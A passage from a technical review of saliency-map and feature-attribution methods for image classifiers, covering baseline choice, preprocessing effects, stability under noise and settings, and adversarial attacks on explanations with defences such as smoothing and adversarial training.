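They compared several alternatives, each of which has its own drawback:

- The valid image farthest from the input avoids blind spots, but it contains a lot of information about the input and so does not represent missing information.
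- A blurred copy of the input is an intuitive picture of missing detail, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.
- Random noise has no fixed colour, but some of its pixels will happen to match the input, so one has to average over many samples.
- Images from the training data are realistic. *Expected gradients*, which averages integrated gradients over such images, needs more samples to converge.

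The last option also solves the problem of constant shifts. If someone adds m to the whole dataset, every baseline drawn from it also shifts by m, even if nobody knows what m is. The same is true of the dataset's average image.

Sundararajan and Najmi show another way that using the data as a reference can go wrong, this time in SHAP. One version of SHAP represents a missing feature by averaging the model's output over cases that share the values of the remaining features. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but this version of SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven because they are correlated with features the model uses. When they replaced missing features with values from a fixed baseline, the seven unused features scored exactly zero.

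Later research has produced more options, but *IG2* (2024) notes that there is no consensus on the best baseline, and *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that no rigorous theory defines an optimal one. The 2025 paper also objects that expected gradients counts every baseline equally, even those irrelevant to the input, and proposes weighting them. *FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference as a prediction instead of an image. A constant shift does not affect this reference, since the predictions are the same in both encodings.

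Other papers choose a baseline to suit the purpose. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) covers models that read microscope slides of tissue as lists of numbers computed from small patches. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning, and the dataset's average tends to favour the more common class, so for slides with a tumour the paper takes the baseline from slides without one. The map then shows what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know. This is a narrower question than why the model gave its answer. In weather and climate research, according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), "no information" is ambiguous, and the right baseline could be the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast.

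The choice of baseline does not always matter much. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) compares black, white and two kinds of random baseline for a related method that integrates along a different path. The outlines in the maps hardly changed, although their brightness did. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to locate an object, but less so for someone comparing how much each region contributed.

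### The baseline also decides which method wins

Deleting each map's top-ranked pixels doesn't settle which baseline is best, because the deleted pixels must be replaced with some value, and that value is another baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did best in most of the tests that deleted the top pixels, but the blurred baseline did equally well when those pixels were deleted by blurring them. The researchers declined to name a best baseline.

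Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Back to the Baseline*. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, and the methods' ranking varied greatly with the replacement value.

They also proved that the conflict arises in linear models. Replacing a pixel with zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so this test favours gradient times input and integrated gradients. Adding uniform random noise to the pixel changes the output by an amount that depends on wᵢ but not on xᵢ, so this test favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. For w = (2, 1) and x = (0.2, 1), the second pixel is more important when pixels are replaced with zero, but the first is more important when noise is added. No experiment of this kind can show which ranking is right, since the two tests measure different things.

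The reverse procedure, which starts from a blank image and inserts the most important pixels first, gave much more stable rankings. However, Picard and colleagues found that 80% of methods' scores came from images very unlike the training data, so the rankings may only reflect how soon each map produces an image that resembles that data. Among the replacement values they tested, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training data. They propose a baseline image for each network that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This improves the trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data, but does not eliminate it.

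### Preprocessing in practice

Real preprocessing pipelines do much more than add a constant to the input. A changed map is a fault only if the network can compensate for the change to the input, as it can for the constant shift used by Kindermans and colleagues.

Normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, passes this check. Adjusting the first layer's weights and biases can cancel both operations exactly, so any change in the map comes from the attribution method and its baseline. For ImageNet photographs, the baseline is the main danger. The three colour channels have nearly equal standard deviations (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225), so dividing by them hardly changes how the plain gradient ranks the pixels. In a table with age in years and income in dollars, the division can change the ranking of the features a great deal.

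Putting values into ranges discards information, so a model cannot fully compensate for the change. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. In one example, they left the model unchanged but sorted ages into 12 ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. SHAP's score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. The scores in both explanations still added up to the same decision. A company could use this to hide age discrimination from an auditor.

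Hwang and colleagues then let an algorithm choose the age ranges that would best hide age. For the income model, the explanations still matched the original decision for about 89% of people with two ranges and about 95% with seven. These results may not come from a fixed model, because the paper describes the model in this attack once as trained on the original ages and once as trained on the ranges. In separate experiments, they retrained the model for each encoding, and age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking. That shift reflects changes in both the explanation and the model.

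Computed tomography (CT) gives a clear case in which the function changes. A CT scan records density in Hounsfield units over a much wider range than a screen can show, so radiologists choose a *window*, below which everything becomes black and above which everything becomes white. *Practical Window Setting Optimization for Medical Image Deep Learning* (2018) describes how developers used windows with neural networks, for example by putting three windows into the three colour channels. A window centred on 40 with a width of 350 covers −135 to 215, so tissue at 150 and tissue at 200 look different. A window centred on 50 with a width of 150 ends at 125, so both become white, and no correction to the biases can separate them again.

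Preprocessing can change a model's predictions, in which case a faithful map may need to change too. *Application of artificial intelligence based on contrast-enhanced CT imaging for predicting peritoneal metastasis* describes a model that predicts whether stomach cancer has spread to the lining of the abdomen. Moving away from the recommended 40/350 CT window significantly lowered the model's ability to tell the two groups apart, to between 0.878 and 0.939 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A different normalisation method lowered it to 0.923. *The impact of pre-processing techniques on deep learning breast image segmentation* reports that resizing can have similar effects on networks that outline breast tissue. Compression can also change the predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023)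 uses integrated gradients to investigate why.

These studies measured performance or explained a changed prediction. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) also compared the maps. They used 990 brain scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it. They trained networks of the same design on either whole-head scans or scans from which software had removed the skull. Average accuracy was 71% with the skull and 82% without it, and the LRP maps for the two kinds of scan had an average correlation of only 0.13.

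The networks seem to have learned different things. When Tinauer and colleagues reduced the skull-stripped scans to pure black and white, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter, accuracy stayed at 78% to 82%. The maps still correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with those for ordinary skull-stripped scans. The team concluded that the networks relied on the outline of the brain, which skull-stripping had made conspicuous. The maps' sensitivity to preprocessing thus helped to uncover a possible spurious feature.

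Two things weaken this evidence. The team made the maps with α1β0, the positive-only rule that barely responds to a network's last layers. They also gave each pair of networks the same starting weights and data split, but did not report how similar the maps are when only the starting weights differ. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the low correlation comes from removing the skull and how much from training a second network.

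Hospitals that share a model face a related problem because their scanners and tissue stains differ. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking that maps are stable across sites, since fine detail in a map can reflect the texture of a particular scanner or stain instead of the tissue. It also recommends reporting how the maps were post-processed. Sarpong and Commey would also report the baseline, one of five choices that users of a map rarely see.

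## How much do random noise and arbitrary settings change the map?

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the point (1.00, 0.99), where the first input is larger, and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00), where the second is larger. The two points are only 0.014 apart and the output is 1 at both, but all the importance moves from the first input to the second. Both maps are correct, because a small change in the smaller input doesn't affect the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero shifts the importance in the same way, because the input that is larger at each point is also larger all along the path from the baseline.

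Every ReLU in an image network is also a maximum, max(0, z). Noise too faint to see can switch many ReLUs on or off, which causes the gradient shattering described earlier.

### Random noise in photographs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) mainly studied deliberate changes to images in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, but they used random noise as a control. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had classified correctly, and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same, but for each of gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the 1,000 pixels ranked most important before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average.

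The noise affected only local areas of the maps and had little effect on their overall shape. Ghorbani and colleagues could tell this from how far each map's centre of mass moved, which matched the visible change better than top-k overlap or rank correlation did.

The two results are compatible because top-k overlap counts only exact matches, so it falls as much when importance moves to a neighbouring pixel as when it moves across the image. Suppose an object covers 4,000 pixels with similarly high scores, and noise determines which 1,000 of them rank highest. Two such maps share on average only 25% of their top 1,000 pixels, although both mark the same object.

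Rank correlation can also be too high. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) reports that this often happened on photographs of traffic signs and flowers, compared with what the researchers saw. The low overlap is therefore a serious problem for someone who reads individual pixels, but much less so for someone who only wants to know which object the map marks.

### Averaging over noisy copies

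SmoothGrad is the usual remedy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the gradient at one pixel while changing an image very slightly in small steps. The images looked the same and the network classified them all correctly, but the gradient fluctuated strongly. They concluded that the gradient at one point is less meaningful than the average gradient around it.

In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 often reverses which input is larger. At (1.00, 0.99), the first input remains larger in about 53% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is about (0.53, 0.47). At (0.99, 1.00), it is about (0.47, 0.53). Averaging makes the difference between the two maps about 18 times smaller.

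Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, show that this holds more generally. The fastest rate at which the averaged map can change is proportional to the largest gradient divided by σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise therefore halves the limit, however many pixels the image has. They also prove that the averaged score of pixel i is

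cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the image. A simplified version of LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on the same noisy copies, gives identical scores and is therefore equally stable. Smoothing also helps against deliberate manipulation, according to *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019).

These guarantees apply to the average over infinitely many copies. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. But 50 copies can be too few for a stable ranking. In the example, each copy gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and about 29% of runs with 50 copies would rank the second input above the first. Halving the sampling error in the average takes about four times as many copies.

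### Whose function does the average explain?

SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network. At (1.00, 0.99), the smoothed score (the average output over the noisy copies) is about 1.05, while the model's own output is 1.00. The smoothed score depends almost equally on both inputs, but small changes in the second input don't affect the model's output.

Which map is better depends on the size of the changes the user has in mind. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced infidelity, the measure described earlier of how badly a map predicts changes in the output, and derived the map that minimises it for any given kind of change. For tiny changes to single pixels, that map is the gradient. For normally distributed noise, their formula reduces to SmoothGrad. In the example, with noise of 0.1, smoothing lowers infidelity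 from about 0.0089 to 0.0045. In most of their experiments, moderate smoothing made maps both more stable and more faithful by this measure.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, object that the speckle may be real information about the network. A ReLU network has sharp transitions and sometimes relies on individual pixels, so a smooth map may hide what it does. They measure how fine-grained a map is by its expected frequency,

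∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the strength of patterns with spatial frequency ω. The difference in expected frequency between the original network's map and the smoothed one is the "explanation gap". It compares only the level of detail, so two equally detailed maps that mark different objects would have a gap of zero.

Mehrpanah and colleagues tested whether the speckle comes from the network by training networks with smoothed versions of the ReLU on Fashion MNIST and two collections of photographs. The closer the function was to an ordinary ReLU, the more fine detail the gradient maps contained. They therefore propose training a smoother network, whose plain gradient is easier to read, as an alternative to SmoothGrad.

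Smoothing can also make different networks look alike. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared SmoothGrad maps of a ResNet-50 with plain gradient maps of a robust version, trained to resist deliberate changes to its input. Averaging over a larger number of noisy copies raised the mean SSIM between the two sets of maps to as much as 1.4 times its original value, although neither network had changed. The increase may reflect real agreement that noise had hidden, since both networks recognise the same objects. But a user could easily conclude from the smoothed maps that the networks are more alike than they are.

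### Random seeds, patch sizes and other settings

Many attribution methods have settings that users choose by habit or leave at the default. Bansal and colleagues tested several of these settings on GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and robust versions of both, using 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They changed one setting at a time and compared the new maps with a reference map. The table gives the average SSIM, which would be 1 if the setting made no difference.

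| Method and changed setting | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 copies | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding square, side changed by 1 pixel | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sliding square, side of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

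The last method searches step by step for the smallest area that can be blurred to remove the evidence for a class. Its random seed sets where the search starts. In LIME, the seed determines which superpixels the method hides in each altered copy.

The seed results are the most troubling, because a seed has nothing to do with the image or the network. Two people who run LIME on the same prediction with the same software but different seeds can get noticeably different maps.

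The size of the sliding square is a less arbitrary choice, because the right size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background. Squares of up to 29 pixels hid too little of the ball to change the network's output much, so the maps were blank. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the maps made with large squares marked an area bigger than the ball.

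Even a small change in a map can affect how well it locates an object. Changing the square's side length by one pixel made the localisation error for a given photograph vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with an average error of 0.35 for GoogLeNet and 0.46 for ResNet-50.

Averages over a dataset hide much of this variation. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) reports that most methods' scores on tests that insert or delete the top pixels differed very little across three random seeds. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a seed that improves one image's map may worsen another's, and the changes cancel in the average. The variation still affects a doctor looking at the map for one patient's scan.

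Robust training makes gradient maps much steadier. When Bansal and colleagues added random noise to the photographs, the rank correlation between the gradient maps before and after was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ordinary networks must have averaged below 0.03. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes that such training can improve stability and faithfulness together. But robust training lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.6% to 56.3%, and it did not consistently help LIME or the sliding square. The steadier maps explain the retrained network, so a hospital can't use them to find out why its existing network made a prediction.

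*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists random sampling, optimisation and the choice of settings as sources of inconsistent attributions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) partly addresses a different source of randomness, the seed used to train the network, by scoring whole regions and correlating these scores between networks. The correlations stayed stable across training seeds for ResNet-50 and Inception v3, even though individual maps can vary.

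### How researchers measure stability

The oldest of the usual measures is the local Lipschitz estimate, which *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) introduced for explanations. If E(x) is the map for input x, it is the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ close to x. Between the two points in the example this ratio is 100 for the gradient and 5.6 for SmoothGrad. A related measure from Yeh and colleagues, max-sensitivity, leaves out the division and takes the largest change in the map within a fixed distance of x. Researchers usually estimate both from random samples, which can easily miss the worst case.

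Both measures depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by ten makes a method look ten times as stable, although the heatmap is the same. *Relative input stability* corrects for this by comparing proportional changes:

(‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖E(x)‖) / (‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖)

Stability alone does not show that a saliency method is reliable, because a method that gives the same map for every image is perfectly stable. Yeh and colleagues call such a map vacuous.

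"Stability" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is a set of selected features, and it is stable if adding a few more rarely changes the prediction.

### When should the map change?

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves point out that a map can be unstable even when the method works correctly. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two images, and the maps differ because the network is fragile. A stability score therefore depends on both the method and the network.

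Some papers compare the change in the map with the change in the model's behaviour. *Relative output stability*, from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), divides the proportional change in the map by the change in the logits, for inputs with the same predicted class. A large change in the map therefore counts for less if the logits also changed a lot. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses a similar idea to limit the change in the map to the size of the input change, multiplied by the model's sensitivity to its input and the explanation's sensitivity to the model's output.

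Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, changed the definition of similar inputs. Looking alike is not enough for them, and in one of their examples a network misclassified about half of the copies with faint random noise. Two inputs count as similar only if the logit of the predicted class is also nearly the same:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

For each image, they trained a small generative network to produce such variants, then averaged the distance between the original map and the variants' maps. They did this for well-trained and badly trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. The two X-ray networks had accuracies of 94.5% and 76.5%.

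An ordinary sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the good and bad networks. On the small photographs, integrated gradients was the least stable method for the good network but the fourth most stable for the bad one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both. A measure that isolates the method from the network should do this, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong, since a map that never changed would always rank first.

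"Nearly the same" is also a loose standard. The variants that Kiourti and colleagues show have logits up to 5 away from the original's. Raising one logit by 5 while the others stay fixed multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about 148.

All three proposals have a deeper problem, because a model can reach the same output in different ways. The maximum function is an example. Its output is 1 at both points, but its gradient should change because a different input determines the output at each. The new definition would still count the points as similar, relative output stability would treat the jump in the map as extreme instability, and the drift limit would allow no change at all. A variant in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* compares the map with a hidden layer of the network instead, which comes closer to checking how the model reached its output.

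Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, and they suggest there may be a trade-off between stability and faithfulness. Their faithfulness test replaces pixels with baseline values and compares the change in output with the sum of those pixels' scores. In a linear model, replacing a pixel changes the output by the pixel's weight times its distance from the baseline. The test therefore favours methods that multiply by this distance. Plain SmoothGrad does not, so its low score is weak evidence against smoothing.

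### Stabilising integrated gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried to build stability into the method itself. Their method, ERIG, also follows a path from the baseline to the input, but it divides the change in output at each step among the pixels according to the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. The temperature τ controls how evenly the weights are spread, and a value of 3 worked well on several networks. Because the weights respond less sharply to the gradient as τ rises, the map becomes steadier.

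They tested stability on 100 ImageNet images, with 50 random changes to each. Lower values in the table mean more stable maps. The table includes blur integrated gradients, a variant whose path starts from a blurred image, because it had the best relative stability of the older methods on both networks.

| Method | ResNet-101, max-sensitivity | ResNet-101, relative | ViT-Base, max-sensitivity | ViT-Base, relative |
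|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.468 | 20.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.045 | 12.5 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.175 | 12.5 | 0.065 | 7.1 |
| ERIG | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 4.9 |

Both the ranking of methods and the size of the gaps between them depend on the stability measure. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as integrated gradients by max-sensitivity but less than a third as stable by the relative measure. Across the six networks in the full comparison, ERIG beat the next-best method by factors of 31 to 200 on max-sensitivity, but only 1.4 to 13 on relative stability. Much of the gain on max-sensitivity probably comes from scale, since spreading the same total over many pixels makes every score small.

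The formula also suggests caution about the remaining gain, because its weights are never zero and so even an unused pixel receives some credit. In the example, with a baseline of zero and τ = 3, ERIG gives (0.58, 0.42) at the first point and (0.42, 0.58) at the second. It also gives (0.58, 0.42) at the first point for a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂. The credit that every pixel receives makes the whole map larger, which lowers the proportional change even if the differences between pixels are as unstable as before.

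Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a high temperature makes the map nearly uniform and less informative. In their tests, faithfulness and localisation were best at an intermediate temperature, while the score for low noise kept improving as the temperature rose.

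## Can a small, deliberate change to the input redirect the map?

Random noise reshuffles the highest-scoring pixels but leaves the overall shape of a map much as it was. A carefully chosen change can do far more. Researchers had known since 2013 that faint, well-chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Ghorbani and colleagues asked whether similar changes could alter the explanation while leaving the classification alone. They wrote the attacker's problem as

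maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i and the same predicted class

Here x is the image, δ is the change to it, I is the map and D measures how far the map has moved. ε limits δ so that the change is too faint to notice. In their examples, ε was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They divided each map's scores by their sum, so doubling every score does not count as a change in the map.

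They tried three goals, each with its own D:

- Top-k: lower the share of importance that falls on the k pixels that originally ranked highest.
- Centre of mass: move the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- Chosen region: raise the share of importance inside an area that the attacker picks.

The search takes 300 small steps. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that increases D, then limits its total change to ε. The attacker keeps the image with the largest D among those the network still assigns to the original class. Finding the direction for each step requires the derivative of the map, which for a gradient map is the second derivative of the logit. In a ReLU network this is zero almost everywhere, because the logit is piecewise linear. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore searched with a smooth approximation of the ReLU, then tested the altered images on the original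 network.

### What the attacks achieved

On the 512 photographs from the noise experiment, the top-k and centre-of-mass attacks changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did. The two attacks were about equally effective by rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap, but the centre-of-mass attack had the more visible effect. The network's confidence in its answer hardly changed.

The chosen-region attack has no average result because each photograph needs its own target. In one example, SqueezeNet classified the photograph as a trailer truck both before and after the change, but the maps from gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all moved to the cloud above the truck.

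Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack. Ghorbani and colleagues do not explain why, but two features probably help. The method averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, so changing the input by δ moves a point a tenth of the way along the path by only a tenth of δ. It also multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline, which keeps the image's outline in the map, though this happens even with a random network.

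### Why many tiny changes add up

The change in a gradient map is approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry for pixels i and j is the rate at which the score of pixel i changes as pixel j changes. In a linear model H is zero and the map never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore looked at the next simplest model, a single unit S = g(w·x) with a curved function g. Its gradient is g′(w·x)w, and each pixel's score changes, relative to its old value, by

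(w·δ) · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

The attacker can make w·δ large by moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. All the contributions then add up, and w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and their squares sum to 1, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 28 for an MNIST digit. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and w·δ is typically about ε. For the colour image, the deliberate change therefore shifts w·δ hundreds of times as much as noise of the same strength. This fits the finding that maps for CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, were harder to attack than those for ImageNet.

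But this calculation explains only the size of the change. Every pixel's score changes by the same proportion, so the normalised map stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues present the single unit as the simplest model open to attack, but by their own normalised measure an attack cannot change its map.

An input change can alter the pixels' ranking in the map only if several units react differently to it. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) from the noise experiments equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The linear part contributes (0, 1) to the gradient, and the ReLU adds (1, −1) when it is on. Switching the ReLU off changes the map from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

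Having several units also makes it easier to change the map without changing the prediction. With a single unit, the change that moves the scores most also moves the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer whose units have weights at right angles to one another. In this network, the gradient changes fastest along the weights of one particular unit, while the output changes fastest along a weighted sum of all the units' weights. If 100 units contribute equally, the angle between these two directions is about 84 degrees, so a step that changes the map as much as possible barely affects the output. They also measured the angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described the two directions as orthogonal.

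### Steering the map to a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a more ambitious goal. They wanted the map to match a picture of their choice, and searched for the change δ that minimises

‖h(x + δ) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, hᵗ is the target, g is the list of the network's outputs and γ sets how strictly the outputs must stay the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog got the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a sentence announcing that someone had manipulated it.

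The attack worked on VGG-16 against six saliency methods, with 100 images for each. The network gave every image the same class as before, and the change in its vector of class probabilities typically had a length of about 0.001. Results were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

Two of the six methods, PatternAttribution and guided backpropagation, had produced stable maps in the earlier tests with shifted or altered inputs. But guided backpropagation depends on which ReLUs are active in the forward pass, and an attacker who targets the map can exploit that.

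Dombrowski and colleagues explain the vulnerability geometrically. Images with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. If the contour is a circle of radius r, moving a distance s along it turns the gradient by s/r radians, so the same movement turns the gradient 100 times as far on a circle with one hundredth the radius. For max(x₁, x₂), the contour where the output is 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) lie on either side of the corner, so their gradients are at right angles.

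A ReLU network's surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at such kinks. To get a finite bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

which rounds off the kink and approaches the ReLU as β grows. For two images p and p₀ on the same surface they proved that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the sharpest curvature nearby, d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. Halving β halves the limit on how far the map can turn. The theorem assumes the gradient never gets close to zero. It bounds only the worst case, so it does not predict how far a particular map will turn.

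### Attacks without access to the network

Keeping a network's weights secret does not rule out such attacks. Both attacks above need gradients, but *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that steers a map towards a chosen target without using the model's internals. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) presents an attack that needs only the predictions and the maps. It works in a single step by faintly blending parts of another photograph into the image.

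They compared the attack's effect with that of random noise on two networks trained on ImageNet, using a version of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT. On ResNet-18, a mild attack changed the maps by 38%, against 35% for noise, so the attack added little to the effect of noise. At the weakest setting, noise changed the maps more. The result for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 is much more worrying, because the mild attack changed the maps by 72%, against 32% for noise. In both cases, the network's confidence in its original answer changed by only about one percentage point.

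Each percentage is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps divided by the original map's total, so doubling every score would count as a 100% change even though the heatmap would look the same. The blended parts also come from an object of another class, and a faithful map may have to change because of them. Still, this method needs only predictions and maps, so an attacker can use it when an operator shows users both.

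### Is the method or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues reply that the map is correct and the network is fragile. This is true by definition for the plain gradient, which measures the effect of infinitely small changes. In the altered photograph of the truck, tiny changes to the cloud really do affect the logit more than tiny changes to the truck. But someone who looks at the map usually wants to know what in the picture made the network answer "truck", and the gradient can be correct without answering that question. The two photographs look the same to that person, so an explanation that moves from the truck to the sky doesn't help.

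The experiments suggest that how easily a map can be redirected depends on both the saliency method and the network. On the same network and photographs, integrated gradients was harder to attack than the plain gradient. Smoothing can also recover much of the original map from a manipulated image without changing the network. The same gradient method gives much steadier maps for some networks than for others, depending on how they were trained.

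Kiourti and colleagues require an attack to leave the logits nearly equal. Their objection is partly justified against the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, who required only that the class stay the same. It is weaker against Dombrowski and colleagues, who also kept the logits nearly constant in tests across four networks and still moved the maps to the target.

How much of the movement comes from the method and how much from the network remains unmeasured in these experiments.

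### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing as a remedy, which keeps the ReLU network for predictions but computes the map with softplus in place of ReLU. In the example of the maximum, a β of 10 changes the map at (1.00, 0.99) from (1, 0) to about (0.52, 0.48), and the map at (0.99, 1.00) from (0, 1) to about (0.48, 0.52). The angle between the two maps falls from 90 degrees to about 6. But the map now explains a slightly different function, whose output at the first point is about 1.06 instead of 1.00. With a β of 1, that output would be 1.69.

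For a single unit, β-smoothing provably equals the average gradient over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, much like SmoothGrad. It needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each copy. Both methods recovered the original map from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map instead, but this worked much less well.

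Replacing a trained network's ReLUs with softplus can severely reduce its accuracy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained a ResNet-50 to 77% accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. When they made this replacement, the maps became almost impossible to redirect, but accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. A vision transformer's accuracy fell less, from 67% to 59%. The loss depends on β, so anyone who uses β-smoothing should check the smoothed network's accuracy.

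Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that at small β the gradient maps resembled those of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP. Those methods respond little to the last layers, so heavily smoothed maps need their own randomisation test.

Some researchers want a guarantee instead of a test against known attacks. *Randomised smoothing* classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which provably stays the same for every input within some distance R. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to each pixel of a map by treating the map as a sorting of pixels into categories. With two categories, "important" and "unimportant", the standard formula is

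R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the more common label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A change of 8 in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even with p at 99.9%, covering it would take noise with a standard deviation of almost 4, several times the full range of the pixels. Guarantees of this kind are therefore realistic only for much smaller changes than the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues allow.

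### Training a steadier network

Adversarial training searches at each step for the small change that most increases the network's error, and then trains the network on the altered image. Its purpose is to protect predictions, but it also makes gradient maps steadier and more like the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the resemblance with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of z·x. The distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

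|x·z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient z. For the image (3, 4), a gradient of (1, 0) gives a distance of 3, while a gradient that points the same way as the image gives 5, the maximum. A robust linear classifier therefore has a gradient that resembles its images. In a ResNet-50 that they trained with increasing penalties on its gradients, the resemblance also grew with robustness. On MNIST it grew at first and then levelled off.

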